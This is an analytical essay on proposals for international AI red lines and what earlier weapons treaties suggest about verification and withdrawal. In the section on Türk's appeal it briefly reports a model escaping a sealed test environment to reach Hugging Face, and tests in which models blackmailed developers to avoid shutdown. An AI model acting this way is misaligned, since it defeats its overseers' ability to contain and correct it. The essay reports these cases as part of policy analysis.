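Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The Future Society runs the campaign with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris. In their statement, the signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In its launch press release, CeSIA (2025) argued that separate national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders.

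The statement does not specify any red lines. It would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds, a phrase that describes companies better than armies. The campaign's website gives examples of red lines, several of which would restrict governments. The organisers divide the examples into uses and behaviours and stress that they do not endorse any particular one.

| Example prohibition | Type | Would it limit governments' own conduct? |
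|---|---|---|
| Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons or take critical command decisions | Use | Yes |
| Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control | Use | Yes |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) | Use | Yes |
| AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | Use | Yes, including fake online contacts run by a spy agency |
| Superhuman persuasion that manipulates large populations | Use | Yes, including state influence operations |
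| Sexual abuse images of children and manipulative contact with minors | Use | Mainly companies |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Only if a state gives up control of its agent |
| Systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Mainly developers |
| Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Behaviour | Mainly developers, and an official could give the authorisation |
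| Systems that nobody can shut down at once if humans lose control | Behaviour | Yes, if armed forces develop them |

The campaign overstates how much governments have already agreed. It presents the nuclear red line as settled between the United States and China, but the two presidents' 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not other command decisions. The campaign also cites a 2021 recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. Britain was a member and still intercepts communications in bulk.

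The organisers want any treaty to have three main parts: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee the treaty. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. This arrangement works well for regulating companies, but a government would be less reliable at licensing and punishing its own army, so the limits on states would depend heavily on the independent body.

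More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call, up from about 200 and 70 at its launch, but no national government has. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, signed as individuals, but neither company is on the list of organisations. Chinese support is substantial and includes the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the developer Z.ai.

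### The 2026 deadline

The campaign suggested that states could endorse first red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, then define a fuller set at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations on an agreement, or a group of willing states could open them. Opening negotiations is a more modest goal than that of the Global Call, which asks for a finished agreement by the same date.

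In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement in favour of "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. It contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The Geneva meeting did not produce an agreement either. In September, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) noted that the deadline was four months away and no agreement existed. There was still no agreement in early December.

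The campaign can claim some progress in narrowing the range of risks under discussion. Within six months it held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The participants had chosen to attend meetings about red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments in general think. The six areas don't include mass surveillance, although the campaign uses it as an example and the experts in London had discussed it.

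### Türk's appeal to the Human Rights Council

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 with a speech, *HRC63* (2026), calling for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. He wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains, "at a minimum", to agree on red lines, with independent verification. He also planned to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

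Türk did not list the red lines. He came closest when he said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Both examples concern how a system behaves, so the duty would fall on developers. Neither example is wholly hypothetical. The Next Web reports that in July OpenAI confirmed one of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several developers have also published tests in which models used blackmail.

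Elsewhere in the speech, Türk joined calls to restrain governments with an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, after reports that Russia had used such drones and Ukraine had tested them. He also named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia among the countries where digital surveillance is becoming a stronger tool of repression, but did not propose a red line on using AI for it.

The reference to supply chains is the most original part of the appeal. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Places like these could in principle make their exports conditional on the buyer respecting a red line, even if the United States and China had not agreed to that line. Türk did not propose this, and it would be risky for places that depend on American protection. The Human Rights Council could not order it, because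 its decisions do not bind states.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

Türk welcomed two new UN bodies as recent progress. The General Assembly created both without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can so describe the evidence of a danger, but it cannot tell governments to ban anything. It presents its report to the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. In a preliminary report, the panel found that AI's capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern them.

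Military uses appear to fall outside the mandates of both the panel and the dialogue. The July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited both to "the non-military domain". The Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, excludes civilian AI.

This division between civilian and military AI is awkward for a general list. The Global Call's organisers hoped that the panel would publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. Such a brief could cover self-replicating systems or police surveillance, but not autonomous weapons or nuclear command. Intelligence agencies are harder to place because many are civilian, while the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Similar surveillance could therefore fall inside the panel's mandate in one country and outside it in another. A treaty covering all ten of the campaign's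 examples would need a forum that combined the UN's civilian and military tracks, which neither of these bodies can do.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to agree on a declaration called the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six states to sign: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but only the Canadian one includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

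The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also want faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down models "within their control", including during training. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which removes a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Governments promised whistleblowers safe channels for raising concerns and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

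None of these commitments is a red line. The declaration gives governments the role of regulating AI and receiving warnings, but sets no limit on how their own armies or intelligence agencies use it. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the text is too weak and points to the absence of shared risk limits. If a developer's tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer would have to disclose that risk, but whether it could still release the model would depend on national standards.

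The promise about shutdowns could still affect military customers. It arguably excludes the models that Anthropic has delivered to the Pentagon but covers those that OpenAI runs in the cloud. Under the Paris Call, the power to cut off a model is a safety feature, but after the appeals ruling against Anthropic it could also be grounds for blacklisting. An American company could therefore increase its risk of being blacklisted at home by keeping this promise.

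The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

### The Manchester Compact

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

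*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

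These are principles rather than red lines, despite Burnham's phrase about a line in the sand. The first might support a limit on governments if it applied to armed forces, since it resembles NATO's requirement that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. But a government could satisfy it while using AI to identify its critics, as long as the AI did what its operators wanted. The fourth does not define who counts as a bad actor. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as Britain and the United States, and no member is likely to accept a definition that covers its own security services.

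The announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, nuclear command or government surveillance. Britain is expanding its own military AI, as Cole and Wilkinson describe, so it has a reason to keep the Compact focused on developers. A more practical reason is that many governments that would never discuss their weapons at a G20 summit might accept common tests for commercial models.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an assessment for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the United States and China on board. The G20's consensus rule supports that judgement, because either country could block the Compact. Only four of the nine states that signed the Paris Call (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are G20 members in their own right, so Burnham would have to persuade 15 other countries,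 the EU and the African Union.

| Proposal | Limits on what governments may do | Limits on what developers may build or release | Support | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | Examples only, including bans on AI nuclear launch, killing without human control and mass surveillance | Examples only, including bans on unauthorised self-replication and systems nobody can shut down | Over 300 people and 90 organisations, no national government | No agreement, with the deadline weeks away |
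| Türk's appeal | A ban on weapons that kill without human involvement | Red lines without a list; AI that escapes testing is "too powerful" | The UN human rights chief | An appeal with no legal force |
| Paris Call | None | No bans; promises on testing, disclosure and shutdown | Nine states, with AI companies and research groups | A political declaration, open to new signatories |
| Manchester Compact | None named | No bans so far; guardrails on control, openness and outside checks | The British government | A proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

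### What exactly would the lines be?

Critics of the Global Call first objected that it did not list specific red lines. One wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that "The central question is what are the lines!" Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA, replied that the campaign's published Q&A gave examples. He conceded that some red lines others had suggested were useless and that a few might do harm. The campaign holds that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together.

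That was a sensible way to assemble a broad coalition, but it limits what can be inferred from the signatures, since a former president and an OpenAI executive can both sign a call for red lines without agreeing on any particular one. The organisers left out the word "extinction" for a similar reason. In the discussion under *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, they explained that including it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They preferred to write about losing "meaningful human control", which they considered more concrete for policymakers.

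Other readers found the examples too broad. One objected that a ban on self-replication could cover evolutionary algorithms, which are ordinary programs that copy and vary possible solutions to a problem. Another reader replied that such copies stay inside a contained system that anyone can switch off. A careful definition could probably exclude these algorithms.

A red line on AI self-improvement is harder to draw. An organiser defended one as a way to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But AI companies already use their models to write code and train new models, and experts at The Future Society's London session warned that any threshold on such a continuous process would look arbitrary. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether rubber-stamping the AI's decisions would count as human control. The weapons talks have struggled with the same question, which arises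 when an officer approves 50 targets in ten minutes.

The London participants also expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough, on the grounds that their side had to win the AI race. The French and British texts contain no rule that would prevent this.

### American and Chinese reluctance

Each government has signed at least one general text. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025) reported that China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain declined. Britain objected that the statement did not go far enough on national security. The United States and China then both signed the New Delhi text but not the Paris Call. All three texts were voluntary, so a lack of legal force is not enough to persuade either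 government to sign. The Paris Call's requests for outside evaluation and official oversight of developers may have made it harder for the United States to accept.

The Global Call's organisers reply that red lines are the minimum that rival states can agree on, because disasters that cross borders threaten all of them. This argument is persuasive for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can stop. But rival states have no such shared interest in preventing mass surveillance, which is also the weakness of Amodei's proposed taboo. The campaign also lists US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with American opposition to global rules at the UN.

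Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. Events in 2026 offer limited support for this. Burnham's announcement followed a cyber attack on Britain's welfare ministry, and he said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He responded with a review of government cyber defences and a call for international guardrails. A worse incident might produce firmer rules, but they would probably address only what had just gone wrong. An escaped model, for example, would lead to controls on developers but not necessarily to changes in how armies choose targets.

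Some states could also start without the United States and China, as the organisers suggest with their "coalition of the willing". This could do a good deal to limit developers. If Japan, Canada and the European countries refused to admit models that failed a common test, American and Chinese companies would have to pass it or lose their customers there. The coalition would have less influence over models that companies used only internally, and almost none over the American and Chinese armed forces, which do not need access to its markets to use a model at home.

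## What earlier weapons treaties show

A coalition that set limits on AI without the United States and China would be doing what supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. Governments have also agreed to limit blinding lasers, biological and chemical weapons, American and Russian nuclear missiles, and cyber operations. The limits that held best either covered weapons armies hardly wanted or came with inspections. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch would meet the first condition, but most other proposed red lines on government AI would meet neither.

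### Blinding lasers, banned early

In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering foreign buyers the ZM-87, a portable laser designed to injure eyes two or three kilometres away. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could also blind. That October the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against such weapons, before any army had used them widely.

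The ban is narrow. It forbids states from using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not from developing or stockpiling them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if someone goes blind as a side effect.

Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban on blinding lasers since the 1980s. Blindness frightens soldiers as much as civilians, and governments worried that cheap portable lasers would reach terrorists. Generals gave up little, because the lasers they valued most stayed legal. The Pentagon renounced blinding lasers a month before the protocol and soon cancelled its rifle-mounted system. China, Russia and the United States all joined later.

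The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have used purpose-built blinding lasers on a large scale. The protocol may be part of the reason, but weak demand for these weapons would also explain much of this.

### The mine ban and the countries that left it

More than 100 countries already had anti-personnel mines when campaigners tried to ban them. CCW talks in the mid-1990s produced only modest new limits, because the countries that used mines most could block anything stronger. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those countries. At the end of a conference of 50 states in October 1996, he invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty, and 122 countries did.

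Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. Many accepted these terms because mines kept killing civilians long after wars ended, and because their armies thought other weapons could do the job. Each party reports on its own compliance every year, and a majority of parties can order a fact-finding mission. Campaigners do much of the remaining checking through an annual report, Landmine Monitor. As of its 2026 edition, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

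Five of those countries have now left. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and that Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. More countries have left this treaty than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. It had 166 parties before the withdrawals and has 162 now, because one country has also joined.

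All five border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. A study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war, but also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that the country now plans to buy a million new ones for €100 million, with production to start in 2028. This plan is compatible with Finland's signing of the Paris Call on AI safety, despite the awkward contrast the title points to, because the Paris Call limits none of Finland's weapons.

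Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor had found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones.

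Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the total partly to new use, production and acquisition. The five withdrawals can hardly have caused those casualties, because none took effect before the last days of the year. They do show that a country can keep a ban for many years and still drop it when a neighbour's war changes its view of the weapon.

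### Germs and chemicals: two treaties, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. American officials considered germs slow and unpredictable in battle, and feared that poorer countries might acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had little to give up under the treaty, and most other governments had even less.

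The Biological Weapons Convention bans holding germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention, joined it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

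Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Russia and the United States still accuse each other of violations. None of the 189 parties has ever withdrawn, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because without inspections a government can cheat and remain in the treaty.

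The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and has 193 parties. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s had revived fear of these weapons, and the end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable. The chemical industry helped work out the inspection rules. Countries also had a commercial reason to join, because members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members.

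Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention declares its chemical weapons stocks and relevant factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watch the destruction of weapons and visit commercial plants. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and by July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it. Any party can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, though none has.

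The system has worked much less well against governments that lied. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, but international investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denied. Even so, inspectors had evidence against Syria within about a year, whereas under the biological treaty the Soviet Union hid an entire weapons industry for almost two decades.

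### START: counting missiles

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. START I, signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads. New START took effect in 2011 and lowered the cap to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both governments still saw a use for nuclear weapons, but *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) explains that they decided they could meet their security needs with fewer.

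The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the United States and Russia checked each other's missiles. They exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but the number had to be visible. Every missile had a unique identifier. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its main factory, so that American satellites could look for it. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and according to a US State Department factsheet, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, both used all 18 in 2011.

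The counting rules were sometimes arbitrary. A bomber that could carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, because neither side normally kept such weapons on its aircraft, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. Negotiators accepted a less accurate number because they could check it.

The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging American non-compliance. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so it could not be extended past 5 February 2026.

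President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits informally for another year. Trump first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang (2026)). Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said Russia was violating it (DW (2026)). American officials also objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

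The presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue is unlikely to replace the treaty soon. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the conditions for official disarmament talks did not yet exist, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

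### The UN's norms for cyber operations

Of the six precedents, only the 2015 cyber norms deal with software. Experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Some set limits, for example that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. Others are positive duties, such as reporting software flaws responsibly.

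Governments could agree partly because the norms created no legal duty. Russia wanted a treaty and the United States did not, and voluntary norms committed neither to the other's plan. The text also left each government to decide what international law prohibits. No body investigates breaches, so a victim has to identify the attacker itself, which can take months or years.

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied involvement. Ukraine's grid suffered further attacks in later years.

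In 2021 every UN member endorsed the norms again, so governments seem to find them useful, if only for condemning rivals. But the wording leaves a large gap. In 2024 the United States and its partners reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. China denied this. Because the intruders had not damaged anything, it was debatable whether they had violated the norms.

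### How AI compares

The table puts three uses of AI beside the six precedents.

| Subject | Military or intelligence value | Can outsiders see it? | Civilian use of the same technology | Who had it when talks began | In use before the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, since other lasers stayed legal | Injuries yes, a laser's purpose less so | Wide for lasers in general | A few developers | Hardly |
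| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Yes, in depots and in the ground | None | More than 100 countries | Yes, for decades |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low and unpredictable | No, the laboratories look ordinary | Very wide | A few countries | Rarely |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Limited against troops with masks | Partly, through factories and residues | Wide | Eight declared stockpiles | Yes |
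| Long-range nuclear forces, 1991 | Very high | Yes, mostly by satellite | Little | The two parties and a few others | Nuclear bombs in 1945, missiles never |
| Cyber operations, 2015 | High | Poorly | Complete overlap | Dozens of countries | Yes |
| AI weapons that select people | High | Poorly, because the difference is in the software | Wide | Many armies could build them | Reportedly |
| AI able to order a nuclear launch | Low | No | Wide for the models, none for the launch link | Nine nuclear-armed states | No known case |
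| AI for mass surveillance | High | Hardly at all | Very wide | Many governments | Yes |

A red line on AI nuclear launch has most in common with the laser protocol. No government is known to want a system that lets AI launch nuclear weapons, few countries could build one, and a ban would come before any use. But violations would be harder to detect. Doctors can examine people blinded by a laser, whereas a computer's authority to launch would stay hidden inside a command network until it was used. The laser protocol also offers little guidance on autonomous weapons in general, because it covers only lasers designed to blind people. The Geneva draft defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, so it includes many weapons that armies want to keep.

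The mine ban is the obvious model for weapons that select people, since both kinds of weapon attack without anyone choosing the victim. Palayer and Bruun note that armies already have AI that helps them choose targets, with reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine. But destruction is much easier to reverse for software than for mines, because a country can reinstall deleted targeting software from a copy the same day, while replacing destroyed mines requires building a factory. Finland will need about two years after leaving the treaty just to start production.

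The biological and chemical treaties are the best guide to drafting, because they deal with technology that has legitimate uses. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, so these treaties ban purposes rather than equipment. A promise not to use AI to find people by their political opinions would also ban a purpose. But a limit on AI would lack two advantages that these treaties had. Chemical weapons leave traces that a laboratory can identify, and most professional armies could manage without chemical or biological weapons. A search for dissidents leaves only computer records, which the government that ran it controls.

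START is the best evidence that rivals can accept limits on weapons they value highly. It worked because each side could count the other's missiles, and a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Software makes this test much harder to pass, because a government could install one concealed targeting program on ten thousand drones. Negotiators could still choose something simple to count, such as officers' signed records for each target.

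The cyber norms involve the same kind of technology as AI and have the same problems of secrecy and proof. They are a discouraging precedent for voluntary red lines, since states kept attacking infrastructure and denying it. Surveillance may be even harder to limit than cyber attacks. A country whose power grid fails knows something has happened and has reason to complain. But if a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, no other state suffers directly, and the citizens may never find out.

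### How long a limit lasts and how a state can leave

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, considers a hypothetical agreement between NATO members and China to cap the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. It examines how eight earlier agreements and pairs of agreements handled duration and exit. None of the earlier agreements includes a condition for ending once its purpose has been achieved. Most only set out how a country can leave before then.

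Many weapons treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Each government judges for itself whether that has happened. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other parties still do not accept that it left lawfully.

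Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke argues that governments will hesitate to join an AI agreement they cannot leave, because their view of the risks may change quickly. If they join anyway, they may be more likely to break it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would use those years to work out when the cap could safely rise. If governments could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Individual countries could leave after four months' notice, a period based on the fastest known construction of a data centre for frontier AI. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, the parties would learn of it when construction began and could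 be free of the cap by the time the data centre was finished.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Can a party leave during a war? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol | Unlimited | 12 months | No | No withdrawals |
| Mine-ban treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | No | Five withdrawals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nothing forbids it | No withdrawals |
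| START I | 15 years | 6 months | Nothing forbade it | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Nothing forbade it | Expired in 2026 |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | Not discussed | Proposal only |

Finke's four-month notice period would be too short for a red line on how governments use AI, because his calculation assumes that a country leaving the agreement must build something first. An army that had promised not to let AI choose human targets might already own the drones and the software, and could start letting AI choose them on the day its notice expired. A longer period would give other countries more time to persuade it to stay, or to prepare their defences.

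If the Geneva talks produce a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, the Convention's exit rule would apply to it. A party would have to give a year's notice, and if it was at war when the year ended, it would remain bound until the fighting stopped. This would prevent a government from dropping the limit mid-campaign. It could also encourage nervous governments to leave early, as Finland and Poland did with the mine ban, or never to join. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the mine ban suggests that a country fighting for survival may ignore such a rule.

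A fixed-term treaty can lapse because nobody has negotiated a successor. New START expired this way, although Russia had offered to keep to its limits. A short term makes sense for a limit adopted because AI is currently unreliable, since engineers may make it more reliable. It makes much less sense for a ban on tracking people for their political views, since better technology would make that practice more dangerous.

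### Does a ban matter to countries that stay out?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often argue that it would influence the major powers even if they refused to join. A ban can make a weapon shameful, so that using it harms a government politically. It can shrink the market, since manufacturers lose customers in every country that joins. Allies that have joined may also refuse to help with operations that involve the weapon.

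American policy on mines is the best evidence for this view. The United States never joined the mine ban, arguing that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Yet Abramson records only one American use after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also produced no new mines, transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and paid more than any other country to clear mines worldwide. Similarly, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, stopped making them in 2016, eight years after other countries agreed to ban them. It cited the political climate among its reasons.

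This restraint may have had causes other than the treaty. Congress had stopped exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing. For most of the following decades, the United States fought abroad with command of the air and had little need for defensive minefields. Because it was not a party to the treaty, it could change course without giving notice. On 2 December 2025 Hegseth signed a memo that cancelled the previous administration's restrictions. The memo removed geographic limits on the use of mines and let commanders decide when to lay self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans.

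The other holdouts are stronger evidence against the argument. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports extensive use of mines by Russia and Myanmar, neither of which is a party. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether is also discouraging. It has 95 signatories, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed, and there is little sign that it has reduced any arsenal.

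A ban can probably restrain a country that has not joined it if that country has a free press, allies inside the treaty and no urgent need for the weapon. The evidence does not support expecting the same from Russia in a major war, and it suggests that a ban's influence can fade after a change of government.

Some of the pressures that made the mine ban effective would be weaker for AI. Campaigners could show photographs of children who had lost legs to mines, and anyone could see what had injured them. The damage from a bomb doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Commercial pressure would also be weaker, because an AI developer that lost a few military customers would still have its civilian ones, while a company that makes mines sells only to armies. That pressure might work better on firms that make complete weapons, such as drones designed to hunt people.

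Pressure from allies may be the most promising of the three. FOI expects the return of mines to complicate the close military cooperation between Finland and Sweden, because Sweden interprets the mine ban strictly. The two governments will have to decide how Swedish troops can fight beside Finnish units without helping them lay mines. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could create the same difficulty for the United States by refusing to host weapons that attack people on their own or to share targeting data with them. The United States could still use such weapons alone, but they would be a poor choice for operations that depend on European bases and intelligence.

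## How compliance could be checked

New START's inspectors could count warheads, but inspectors checking a promise about how AI is used would have much less to count, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same computers. Researchers have proposed many ways for one party to an AI agreement to gain confidence that another is keeping it, and in 2026 a few teams tested parts of these systems. Most of this research concerns limits on training very large models, so it is less useful for checking what an army or an intelligence agency does with a model it already has.

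### Why a limit on use is harder to check than a limit on numbers

An analyst could use the same model, chips and data to search intercepted messages for threats of violence and then for supporters of an opposition party. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that trained experts confirm independently, such as the neutron readings that were once used to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for AI.

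Software is also easy to change. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Altmann (2024) points out that even if an army let inspectors read a drone's control program, the army could quickly upload another version that lets the drone attack on its own.

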